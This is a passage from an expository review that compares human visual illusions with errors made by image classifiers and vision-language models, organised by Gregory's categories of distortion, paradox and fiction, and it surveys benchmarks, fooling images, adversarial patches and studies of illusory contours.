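The match is striking, but the final layer contains 1,000 scores, which could move closer to their earlier values even if nothing in the network represents a dark spot. The effect also arose in late layers of VGG-19, whereas most theories of the human illusion place its origin early, in the retina or the first visual area of the brain. Sun and Dekel found a much weaker effect in ResNet.

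### Whether the same error has the same cause

The 2024 study of diffusion models attributes both human and machine illusions to the observer using the statistics of natural pictures to interpret unusual ones, which is essentially the view that illusions are out-of-distribution errors. It is fairly weak evidence for this view that networks and people err in the same direction, because a target can only shift in two directions. If a network's shifts were random, it would match people on at least eight of ten independent illusions about 5 per cent of the time. The illusions in these studies also aren't independent, since one filter can affect several of them.

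Networks can also agree with people for reasons unrelated to natural pictures. Yang and colleagues describe networks that learned from human judgements of illusions and reproduced those judgements, sometimes with exaggerated effects. The training taught these networks to copy people's answers, regardless of how people had arrived at them.

The 2019 study also used a more demanding test from experiments on colour vision. A person views a coloured patch on a coloured background, then adjusts a second patch on a neutral background until the two look alike. People's matches shift away from the colour of the first background, an effect called contrast. Gomez-Villa and colleagues simulated this by finding the second patch that produced the same response in the network as the first. In the six simpler networks, the match moved towards the background colour, the opposite of the human result. The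 shifts in the four-layer networks were about as large as people's.

A simple filter could explain much of this. A linear approximation accounted for about 95 per cent of these networks' response, and it blurred colours, so the background leaked into the patch. In more complicated patterns, such filtering can happen to shift colours in the same direction as human vision does. The 80 per cent agreement therefore doesn't require a human-like cause, and the simplest test of colour contrast contradicts that explanation.

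Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for the cause inside the models by comparing each layer's activity for two regions of a picture that have the same colour but look different. Across 35 such pictures, the difference in activity was larger in six noise-removal models than in classifiers. For example, it peaked at 0.71 standard deviations in a diffusion model and 0.29 in a classifier with a similar architecture, which suggests that the training task matters more than the architecture. But one untrained copy of the diffusion model reached 0.74, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

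The researchers then switched off 140 channels (filters applied across the whole picture) that responded differently to the two regions. This reduced the difference in a later layer by 43.8 per cent, while switching off 140 random channels reduced it by only 4.7 per cent. The effect was weaker, with a median reduction of 21.8 per cent, when they chose the channels using some pictures and tested them on others. This is better evidence of a cause than agreement in the output, but only of a cause inside the model.

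The signal also did not measurably shift the pixels of the finished picture when Ranka and Chopra copied the activity produced by an illusion into the processing of a matching picture without one. Sorting models' errors by their outputs would miss an effect like this. Ranka and Chopra suspect that the shifts in the 2024 diffusion study arose differently, because noise destroyed the surroundings faster than the targets. If so, illusion-like effects may have different causes even within diffusion models.

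Other training tasks can produce such effects. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) cites networks that learned to reconstruct pictures from their edges and then reproduced human illusions in which surfaces seem to fill in. Each additional task that leads to human-like illusions makes it harder to infer from an illusion which task human vision resembles.

### Noise, blur and unusual poses

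The standard test of classifiers on damaged images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The damage includes several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as fog and snow, loss of contrast, and heavy compression. Models are not supposed to train on these kinds of damage.

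For each kind of damage, the benchmark adds up a model's error rates at the five levels and divides the total by that of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the model's error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates).

The final score is the average over the 15 kinds, and lower is better. If a model had error rates of 30, 35, 45, 60 and 80 per cent on blurred pictures, and AlexNet had 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the model would score 62.5 for blur. ResNet-50 scored about 77 overall in the original paper. By 2023, the largest DINOv2 model scored about 28. This means that much of the early weakness was not inherent in neural networks.

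Recent networks still have trouble with pictures that change an object's appearance more radically. In 2026, Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on line drawings, dotted outlines, silhouettes and shapes filled with letters or short lines. People recognise over 90 per cent of such pictures. All the networks did much worse, even when any of their top five labels could count as correct. They did best on plain drawings and silhouettes. Vision-language models have done better on some of these pictures, according to a 2025 study that Biscione and colleagues cite.

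Unusual poses cause errors even when the picture is undamaged. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues moved and rotated three-dimensional models of familiar objects and found that a classifier mislabelled them in 97 per cent of possible poses. It could label a school bus on its side a "punching bag". After training on objects in only one position or orientation, seven older networks reviewed in *MindSet* could not automatically recognise them in a new one. Training on rotated objects gave the networks this ability, even for new categories, and it partly extended to objects turned in depth. This suggests that pose failures reflect a general learned bias.

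People have trouble with rotation too. In the Thatcher illusion, a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is inverted. Networks trained to identify faces showed a similar effect in one study that Biscione and colleagues review.

### How to class an error after blur

Suppose a classifier labels a sharp photograph "dog" and a blurred copy "teapot". Engineers would call the blur a distortion, but in Gregory's table it would be a cause, under optics. The wrong label is not a distortion in his sense either, because "teapot" is not a misjudgement of the dog's size, shape or brightness.

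If a classifier labels a blurred picture of a dog "teapot", the error could be an ambiguity, like Gregory's mist, if the blur has removed whatever distinguished the dog from other objects. Even the best possible observer would then be unsure, and a good classifier should divide its probability among the labels that still fit. But if people can easily recognise the dog, the picture still contains enough information to identify it, and a confident "teapot" is a bad inference.

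Retraining can also show whether a damaged picture still contains enough information to recognise the object. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues reported in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that networks trained on one kind of damage could beat people on that kind, yet did very poorly on others. The damaged pictures had contained enough information, but networks without the relevant training had not learned to use it. Many errors on damaged pictures are therefore neither distortions nor ambiguities. The same is true of errors on the bus on its side, as long as enough of it is visible.

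A blurred picture could still produce a distortion in Gregory's sense. Soft edges might make an object seem larger, or lost contrast might make a white wall seem grey. One could train a decoder to estimate an object's size from sharp pictures and then test it on blurred ones. If its estimates were consistently a little too large, the network would have a distortion, even if it still labelled the picture "dog". Either the label or the size estimate can be wrong while the other is right, and ImageNet-C measures only the label.

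The "teapot" label also shows a problem with the columns of the machine table. Either a clean picture or different training pictures might correct the error, in which case the blur and the training would be joint causes. A table that allows one column per error would have to omit one of them.

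## Paradox and contradiction in classifiers

A distortion can be an error in a single judgement, such as the length of a line, but a paradox needs at least two judgements that cannot both be true. An observer who never combines them will not notice the contradiction. Paradox is therefore the hardest of Gregory's classes to find in a classifier, which may not combine the parts of a picture and usually gives only one answer.

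### An impossible whole from possible parts

Gregory explained the Penrose triangle by a rule that features touching in a picture lie at the same distance. In *Impossible Figures*, Macpherson (2010) works through the contradiction that follows. If the corners are labelled a, b and c, the drawing makes c look farther away than a, a farther away than b, and b and c equally far away. Corner c would therefore have to be farther away than itself. Any two of these judgements could be true of a real object, but not all three.

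Macpherson suggests that every impossible figure can be divided into parts that could exist. This would explain why nobody can draw a round square, since each piece of its edge would have to be both straight and curved. It also means that an observer has to combine information from different parts of the figure to notice that it is impossible. Macpherson cites Julian Hochberg's report that adults immediately recognise a four-cornered figure as impossible when its corners are close together, but not when they are far apart.

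The impossibility also depends on the rule about touching features. From one viewpoint, a real object whose ends don't meet gives the same image. Gregory reports in *Perceptual illusions and brain models* (1968) that from there the object looks impossible even to people who know its true shape. An observer who didn't assume that the touching ends were joined would have no reason to find the drawing impossible. A test that counts "nobody could build this" as the right answer therefore requires an interpretation that relies on the human rule.

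Macpherson thinks that people's perception of such figures at least appears to be contradictory, and finds this interesting because many philosophers hold that beliefs cannot be explicitly contradictory. Scientific American's *Paradoxical Perceptions* doubts that the perception itself is contradictory, using the example of M. C. Escher's endless staircase, in which no single part is impossible. If this doubt is justified, the paradox is in a judgement about several perceptions, and a machine would need only such judgements to have a counterpart to the paradox.

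### What one label cannot assert

A softmax classifier cannot produce two conflicting judgements, because its probabilities sum to one. The closest it can come to labelling an image both "cat" and "dog" is to give each a probability of 0.5, but this indicates uncertainty between the two labels.

The same limit prevents the classifier from expressing some truths. Because softmax probabilities sum to one whatever the labels mean, a classifier with both "dog" and "animal" on its list could not give both a high probability, although every dog is an animal.

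A multi-label classifier calculates each probability separately, so it can contradict itself. Suppose it gives a photograph a raw score of 2.2 for "dog" and −1.4 for "animal". These become probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.2. Since every dog is an animal, consistent probabilities must satisfy

P(dog) ≤ P(animal).

The model's answers break this rule. Taken literally, they imply a probability of at least 0.7 that the photograph shows a dog that is not an animal. The probabilities of two labels that exclude each other, such as "indoors" and "outdoors", should add up to no more than one, and a model with a separate output for each label can break that rule too.

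This invented case resembles Gregory's "dark haired blonde". It is also somewhat like the rotating spiral, because separate channels carry incompatible information about the same thing.

But engineers could remove the contradiction without improving the model's vision. They could raise the probability of "animal" to match that of "dog", or lower "dog" to match "animal", and they wouldn't have to find out which answer was wrong.

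### Contradicting oneself and noticing a contradiction

The photograph in the dog example might be ordinary, with the contradiction only in the model's answers. With the Penrose triangle, the conflict comes from interpreting the picture, and a model that answers in words could respond in several ways. It might answer "a triangle", which misses the conflict, or "nobody could build this", which identifies the conflict without contradicting anything. It might also contradict itself by answering, in response to separate questions, that c is farther away than a, that a is farther away than b, and that b and c are equally far away.

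Only the last response is a paradox in the machine version of Gregory's table. People can do both, since they still see the three bars as joined after working out that this is impossible. Asking a model only whether a figure could exist tests detection, and the model could fail because it never formed the conflicting judgements.

The form of the output also limits models that estimate a distance for every pixel. Such a model can give corner c only one distance, so it cannot place c farther away than itself. It would have to bend a bar, break one, or get some of the distances wrong. Its answer might be mistaken, but it would describe a possible surface.

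### Recognising objects from their pieces

A model can recognise many objects without checking how their parts fit together. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, classifiers that cannot make this check. A BagNet scores each small patch of a picture separately for each label, averages the scores across patches, and applies softmax, so the position of a patch has no effect on the result.

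A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide, from pictures 224 pixels wide, had the correct label among its top five for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the level of AlexNet. The models often relied on details that happened to go with an object. They recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold up the fish they have caught. Brendel and Bethge point out that such a model would find more evidence for a bicycle in five loose wheels than in an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

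Such a model is badly suited to detecting impossible figures. If each patch of a Penrose triangle could belong to a real object, no patch contains the conflict, and averaging the patches doesn't compare their depths. At best, the model might learn an incidental clue, such as a type of corner common in impossible drawings.

Ordinary networks can compare distant parts of an image, but some older ones did so very little. Brendel and Bethge turned photographs into textures that kept the local patterns but scattered them across the picture. This made recognition much harder for people, while the accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. They also covered patches of intact photographs, first one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, their separate effects nearly added up to the joint effect, so the network treated them almost independently.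 Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts.

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concluded that such networks detect short edges and their local relations but do not seem to represent an object's overall shape. This may be due more to training than to a fixed limit of the networks. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) argue that these networks can learn spatial relations.

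Newer models do much better when the arrangement is the only clue. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it picks the right animal from nine categories for both pictures, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

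| Model | Pairs with both pictures recognised |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1–6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text | 78% |

The last three are transformers, which can compare any two patches of a picture directly. But the design alone doesn't explain the results, because the two ViT-B/16 models share a design and have similar accuracy on ImageNet, yet their scores here are very different. Their training seems to matter a great deal. The best models scored close to people. Adversarial training and training on repainted photographs hardly raised the score.

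The researchers also limited which patches DINOv2 could compare. Its score fell sharply when patches in the middle layers could exchange information only with close neighbours, but hardly changed when they could exchange it only with more distant patches. This is good evidence that the model uses the arrangement of the whole picture. However, a model can recognise a wolf just by matching the arrangement to a familiar one. To recognise that a figure is impossible, it has to detect that the parts fit no object, including objects not in its training data.

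Heinke, Wachman and colleagues (2021), in *A failure to learn object shape geometry*, tested this ability directly. They trained six convolutional networks to separate line drawings of possible and impossible objects. None could do it reliably, although people could. Heat maps suggested that the background strongly influenced the networks' answers. The team then found that the impossible objects were slightly smaller, which made the amount of background a clue. The networks still failed after the team corrected this. Yet the same kinds of network were highly accurate when local features were enough to sort the drawings, according to the paper's abstract.

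Heinke and colleagues started with a training set of 64 drawings and expanded it to 6,400 by rotating, flipping and zooming. A reviewer objected that the set was very small. They replied that people need no training on such drawings, so training the networks on many more would have made the comparison unfair. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether ordinary training already provides the ability, but it leaves open whether the networks could learn it from more examples.

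### Vision-language models in 2024

On the questions about impossible objects in *IllusionVQA*, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.2 per cent without examples and 59.0 per cent with four. People scored 98.5 per cent. By July 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 64.9 per cent.

In a second test, the models saw two drawings side by side and had to say where the impossible object was. With four possible answers, guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-4V's best score was 49.7 per cent, when it was given four examples and told to reason step by step. The same prompting lowered the score of Google's Gemini Pro from 43.5 to 33.9 per cent. All three human evaluators answered every question correctly on a sample of 200.

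Both models scored 100 per cent when asked to find a particular brand of sports car, so they could tell left from right. Their trouble was apparently with the geometry. They made mistakes even when the examples included the test picture and its correct answer. The main scores may somewhat understate GPT-4V's knowledge of famous figures, though, because the team had removed pictures it could already describe accurately.

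With four examples, GPT-4V beat people in two categories. It scored 69.6 per cent on size illusions, against 63.0 per cent for people, and 82.6 per cent on colour illusions, against 60.9 per cent. The categories were small, so its lead was three of 46 questions on size and five of 23 on colour. Without examples, it did worse than people on size.

The human scores were low because these pictures deceive people. The evaluators were asked how things really were, but presumably sometimes reported how they looked. A model could beat them by measuring the picture accurately, by ignoring the surroundings that cause the illusion, or by learning that the lines in such puzzles are usually equal. The last possibility would help explain why GPT-4o's score on size rose from 45.7 per cent without examples to 93.5 per cent with four. Zhao and colleagues cite later studies that used "anti-illusions" to separate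 errors of perception from errors of reasoning, and conclude that models rely heavily on memorised knowledge when shown classic illusions.

Lacking human rules about depth might help a model with size illusions but hurt it with impossible figures. On Gregory's account, these rules lead people both to misjudge the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines and to find the Penrose triangle impossible. A model that treated both figures as flat patterns could judge the lines correctly but fail to detect that the triangle is impossible.

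### Tests from 2026

More recent results suggest that models still have trouble with inconsistent scenes, although none of these tests scores classic impossible figures separately. Hou and colleagues grouped structural impossibilities with other oddities in a category of anomalies. People scored 87.5 per cent in this category, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 44 per cent. Guessing would give 28 per cent.

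The best model score was far higher on geometric and spatial illusions, at 97.2 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 98.8 per cent for people. But GPT-4-Turbo scored 61.1 per cent on these questions without seeing the pictures, which means many of them could be answered from their wording alone. It scored under 3 per cent on the anomalies without the pictures, so the wording of those questions did not reveal the answers.

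Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, created contradictions between two pictures. They took three views of the same room from different positions, cut an object out of the third view, and pasted it over the same object in the second. A chair, for example, might face a direction that did not fit the camera's movement between the first two views. The model had to name the inconsistent object. This closely matches Macpherson's description of impossible figures, because each view may be possible on its own while the combination is not.

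People found the right object in 84.8 per cent of the 615 pairs, compared with 7.9 per cent by guessing. The best model, GPT-5, scored 34.2 per cent at its lowest setting for reasoning effort and 30.2 per cent at its highest, so more reasoning did not make up for what it had missed. Models tended to fail on the same pairs but chose different wrong objects, which doesn't suggest a shared illusion. Shading that did not match the new position may have helped people, so the test doesn't measure geometry alone.

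*PolyComp* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on problems about assembling solid shapes. It gave three models 120 problems, each presented in three ways. Of the 360 cases, all three models were wrong in 91 and all three were right in 24. Small cavities, hidden contact surfaces and multiple alignments that looked plausible locally were more common in the problems that all three missed. The paper offers this only as a tentative explanation, but it fits the idea that models can judge parts well and still fail to check whether the parts fit together.

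### Whether the class is empty

A classifier that gives a single label cannot produce a paradox, because its output has no way to express a contradiction. This does not mean that it has better vision. Its inner layers might contain conflicting evidence about depth, or none at all, and the label would be the same.

Multi-label classifiers can produce contradictions, but these have little to do with Gregory's impossible figures, because they can occur with any picture and a rule that forces the outputs to agree will remove them. Models that answer in words are better candidates for Gregory's kind of paradox, because they can make several judgements about one drawing. But most of the evidence about these models concerns whether they detect that something is impossible. A model that calls the Penrose triangle "a triangle" has failed to detect the paradox, and may never have made the conflicting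 judgements that produce it.

A better test would have the model compare the depths of two corners at a time, in separate conversations, so that it could not adjust one answer to fit another. The test would include ordinary triangular frames, because a model that guessed would contradict itself on those too. If a model's answers were consistent for the ordinary frames but regularly implied, when combined, that corner c of the Penrose triangle was farther away than itself, the model would have a paradox much like the human one, even if it also answered that nobody could build the triangle.

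## Fictions, or reporting what is not there

A classifier that gives a single label can produce fictions, because a fiction needs only one judgement, whereas a paradox needs several. In a sense every wrong label is a fiction, since it names something that isn't in the picture, so the category of fictions must be narrower than that to be useful. Gregory's two knowledge-based fictions, the Kanizsa triangle and faces in the fire, suggest how to narrow it.

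In the Kanizsa triangle, the gaps in the dark shapes line up. Illusions Index's *Kanizsa Triangle* explains that such an arrangement rarely occurs by chance in nature but often occurs when one surface lies over others. The triangle is therefore a reasonable guess from fairly good evidence, while there is much less evidence for a face in the fire. Gregory included "closure", the tendency to treat fragments as parts of one complete shape, among the general rules that can mislead people in this way.

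In the Times Literary Supplement, Gregory (1972) called all perceptions "essentially fictional", because the brain builds them out of features stored from the past, but he added that they are generally predictive and so essentially correct. On this view, an illusory fiction occurs when the ordinary process of seeing adds something that the scene lacks. Similarly, a classifier that labels television static "lion" has added an animal, whereas one that labels a husky "wolf" has misidentified an animal that is there.

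### Fooling images

Classifiers have labelled images of static "lion". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such fooling images with an algorithm modelled on evolution. It repeatedly picked an image from a collection, changed it at random and ran the classifier on the result. If the new image scored higher for some label than any earlier image had, the algorithm kept it as the best image for that label. This let the researchers evolve images for all 1,000 ImageNet labels at once.

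They generated the images in two ways. In the first, every pixel value could change independently, which produced static. In the second, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which favoured symmetry and repetition. People had already used the second method to breed pictures that both they and a classifier could recognise, so it could produce recognisable objects, but here it mostly produced abstract patterns. The table gives the classifiers' median confidence in the best images.

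| Classifier | Independent pixels | Regular patterns |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, for handwritten digits | 99.99% after 200 generations | 99.99% after 200 generations |
| AlexNet, for ImageNet | 21.59% after 20,000 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

AlexNet's confidence was about as high on the regular patterns as on natural photographs. It was much harder to fool with static, but for 45 of the labels the search still found static that AlexNet assigned to that label with at least 99 per cent confidence.

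Many of the regular patterns contained a feature typical of their label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People who know the label can often see why the classifier gave it. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated element, the confidence often fell slightly, so extra stitching raised the model's confidence in "baseball" even though no real baseball has stitching repeated like that.

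These patterns are quite similar to faces in the fire, because the model applies knowledge of one kind of object to a small part of the usual evidence. But a person who sees a face in the coals also sees the coals, whereas AlexNet had no label for "an abstract pattern", and softmax can give a poor match a high score. These limits don't fully explain the errors, though. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit classifiers with an extra label for fooling images, and the search still found new ones after many rounds of retraining.

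### Patches and false faces

A fooling image fills the whole picture, but an attacker can also add a fiction to an ordinary scene. In the 2017 paper *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues designed a colourful sticker by adjusting its pixels until classifiers labelled many photographs containing it "toaster", with the sticker at many positions, sizes and angles. A classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a banana on a table. When the researchers put the sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence.

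The sticker acts as exaggerated evidence of a toaster and outweighs the banana. People easily see it too, but they recognize it as a sticker. A model that could list several objects might have reported both the banana and a toaster, which would be a purer example of a fiction.

Face detectors allow a more direct comparison with human fictions, because people also see faces that aren't there. In *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton and colleagues collected 5,000 web pictures in which people had marked such faces in objects like clouds and coffee stains. A leading detector of human faces missed most of them. It did better after further training on animal faces, which suggests that people see so many false faces partly because they need to notice animals as well as other people. Both people and detectors were most likely to find false faces in pictures of intermediate complexity, which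 have enough detail to suggest a face but not so much that it gets lost.

People and machines both produce fictions, but mostly from different pictures. A classifier can find a baseball in a pattern where people see none, and a face detector can miss a face that people see in a cloud. Training the detector on more kinds of face changed which false faces it found, so its results also fit the column for knowledge of one category in the machine version of Gregory's table.

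### Edges that nobody drew

The Kanizsa triangle is a harder test, because a network can give the right answer about it without completing any edges. In 2018, Baker and colleagues adapted AlexNet to tell fat rectangles from thin ones and then gave it Kanizsa versions, with only the corners marked. It sorted them well. The researchers then added random noise to the pictures to find which pixels affected the answer. Pixels along the invisible edges affect people's answers but did not affect AlexNet's. The network seems to have relied on the angles of the corner pieces.

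Ehrensperger, Stabinger and Rodríguez Sánchez (2019), in *Evaluating CNNs on the Gestalt Principle of Closure*, found a similar reliance on local clues. They trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet to separate proper Kanizsa triangles from faulty ones. Networks that had learned to spot a corner piece with the wrong angle or rotation did no better than chance when a correctly shaped piece was in the wrong place. Networks trained on misplaced pieces took longer to learn but could then detect the other faults, with error rates between 1.4 and 14.5 per cent. The networks could therefore learn to use the arrangement of the pieces when local clues didn't help, but checking the arrangement doesn't require filling in the missing edges.

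An abutting grating has no corner pieces to hint at the shape. The lines inside the shape are shifted by half a step from the lines outside it, and people see a sharp edge where the two sets of line ends meet. Fan and Zeng (2022), in *Abutting Grating Illusion*, redrew 160 silhouettes of objects this way and tested 109 trained models on them. Most scored near 6.25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among 16 categories. Five models exceeded 20 per cent in at least one condition, and three of those were trained with DeepAugment, which distorts the training pictures by passing them through altered networks.

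One of the DeepAugment models had early filters that responded strongly to the ends of lines. These filters resemble the "end-stopped" cells in the visual cortex that, on one theory, produce illusory edges in people. If that theory is right, the Kanizsa triangle may belong under neural signals rather than rules in Gregory's table.

Behaviour may also be a poor guide to what a network has completed internally. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, criticised Baker and colleagues for treating the network as a black box. They compared a layer's activity for three pictures: a complete triangle, three corners that line up to suggest one, and three corners turned in other directions. Their measure was

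closure = s(aligned corners, complete triangle) − s(disordered corners, complete triangle),

where s is the similarity of the activity for two pictures. If the aligned corners had a similarity of 0.8 to the triangle and the disordered corners 0.6, closure would be 0.2. A network that ignored the alignment would score about zero.

An Inception network trained on ImageNet had positive closure, which grew as the corners' visible edges got longer, as it does in people. The same design had none when trained on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels, and a little when untrained. This suggests that the effect comes mainly from training on natural pictures, helped by the network's design. But Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* that aligned corners might resemble a triangle just because they point the right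 way.

Pang and colleagues tried a network with feedback, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. The network processes one picture repeatedly, and at each step

new activity = β × signal from below + λ × prediction from above + (1 − β − λ) × old activity − α × correction,

where the correction reduces the layer's own errors in predicting the layer below. The network first learned to reconstruct natural photographs. It then learned to separate real squares from four notched discs turned at random. The researchers finally tested it on two new arrangements, with all the notches facing inwards, which gives people an illusory square, or all facing outwards, which doesn't.

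After 100 steps, the network gave the illusory square an average probability of 0.478 of being a square, and the outward-facing discs 0.201. Comparable networks without feedback gave both about 0.002. The average for the illusory square was just under half, so the network did not reliably label it a square. The result for the outward-facing discs shows that feedback also made the network more likely to classify images as squares in general.

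The better evidence comes from the network's reconstructions of the picture. The inside of the illusory square differed in brightness from its surroundings by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction people report. This is faint compared with the 0.3 to 0.6 expected for a real square, but five to ten times larger than the difference for the other arrangements. The effect disappeared when Pang and colleagues removed the feedback by setting λ to zero. A network that had never trained on natural photographs responded similarly to inward- and outward-facing discs. Of all the machine cases, this is the closest to Gregory's postulated surface, and it seems to require both feedback and training on natural photographs.

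### How many images a label covers

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation that would cover both fooling images and small perturbations. It treats every possible picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. CIFAR-10 pictures have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so their space has 3,072 dimensions.

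For any label c, some of these points get that label with high confidence. We can call them the label's confident set:

confident set of c = all images x for which p(c | x) > 0.9.

Nobody can list all the images that a classifier labels "cat", for example, with a probability above 0.9, so Salvatore and colleagues took samples. They started from random noise, adjusted all the pixel values in the direction that most raised the probability of "cat", and reset any value that left the permitted range. They repeated this until the probability passed 0.9, then began again with new noise.

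To estimate the set's dimension, they measured how widely the samples spread. Suppose λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D directions at right angles to one another, chosen so that the samples' variations along them are uncorrelated. Then

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the result is 10. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, the result is close to 1. The table compares confident sets with natural photographs of a single category.

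| Model | Dimensions of the whole space | Confident set | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, which matches pictures to text | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP's sets were just as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". (For CLIP, the researchers used a high similarity to the text in place of a probability, and for ImageNet they lowered the threshold to 0.8.)

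A set that spreads in nearly every direction should come close to nearly every point. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simplified case, in which the confident set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, at a random place in the space. The expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius, and the second term counts as zero if R is larger than √(d/6). The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, so each of them adds 1/6. In the other d directions, only the part of the distance beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts.

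With D = 3,072, the first term is about 510 for a 10-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. In the researchers' simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50. That is still too far for a small perturbation, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, gives a squared distance of only about 3. The ellipsoid therefore shows the direction of the effect, but the argument depends on measurements from real networks.

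Salvatore and colleagues made these measurements on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, from a standard one that attacks always defeated to several that kept over 70 per cent accuracy under attack. As they had predicted, classifiers with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, and random images lay farther from those sets. The average squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. None of the classifiers had been trained to reduce the dimension. Even the most robust classifiers had sets of about 250 dimensions.

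Samples from ordinary networks looked like static, but a few from the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. The recognizable samples came from the labels whose sets had the fewest dimensions, 80 to 140.

The account treats fooling images and small perturbations as results of the same search from different starting points. If the search for "gibbon" starts from static, it soon reaches the gibbon set and produces a fooling image, which is static that the classifier labels with confidence. If it starts from a photograph of a panda, it reaches the same set after a change too small to notice. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distances from natural photographs closely followed those from noise and were slightly shorter. On this account, the starting image determines what people see, and the shape of the set explains the error in both cases.

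There is reason to be cautious about the dimensions, however, because their link with distance is partly a result of the method. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as it reaches the set. If the set is nearby, the samples are still almost pure noise, which spreads in every direction and so gives a high dimension.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers sampled every kind of image that a network would accept as a cat but used ordinary photographs of cats for people. People would still recognise a cat with a little noise in any of the 3,072 values, so the full set of images they would call cats spreads in far more than ten directions. The noise samples are stronger evidence, because no person would confidently call them cats. Although the 18 networks fit the prediction, adversarial training might both shrink the sets and improve robustness without one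 causing the other.

### Illusions reported in ordinary pictures

Vision-language models can report an illusion where there isn't one, a kind of fiction that Gregory's table doesn't include. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten famous illusions so that they no longer deceived. For example, the arrows of the Müller-Lyer figure had obviously different lengths, and the duck–rabbit became an ordinary duck. Ullman showed eight models these altered pictures, the original illusions and simple control pictures.

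The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and a version of Gemini, recognised most of the real illusions but also reported illusions in most of the altered pictures and some of the controls. Ullman had included the controls only to check that the models could answer the questions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", the models treated all or nearly all of the altered pictures as illusions. Ullman concluded that the models were probably matching pictures to similar ones in their training data, and that even their correct answers about real illusions were suspect.

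Ullman scored the answers alone and tested no people. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, added 52 human participants and asked separately how each figure actually was and how it appeared. On real illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for people. The researchers then changed the figures it had got right so that, for example, a circle that had only looked larger really was larger. GPT-4o now answered both questions correctly in only 14.3 per cent of cases. In 81 per cent it was right about the appearance but wrong about the fact, usually because it repeated its earlier answers, whereas people never made this error.

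This failure could be classed as a distortion or a fiction. A model that calls two unequal circles equal has misjudged their sizes, which is a distortion. If it also says that they only look different, it has reported an illusion that is not there, which is a fiction.

A larger study suggests that models fail for different reasons. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions, with altered versions that reversed the right answer. They counted a model as correct only if it answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly. GPT-5 scored 91.7 per cent on the original illusions and 4.5 per cent on the altered ones. In matching pictures without the misleading surroundings, it fell from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent. The researchers compared the two falls:

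87.3 / 44.3 = 1.97.

A ratio well above 1 means that the familiar figure made the model much worse at noticing the change, an effect Sun and colleagues attributed to memory. But about half of GPT-5's fall occurred without the familiar figure, so the model also had some trouble seeing the differences. The Qwen models' ratios were all below 1, which they took as a sign of weak vision more than of strong memory.

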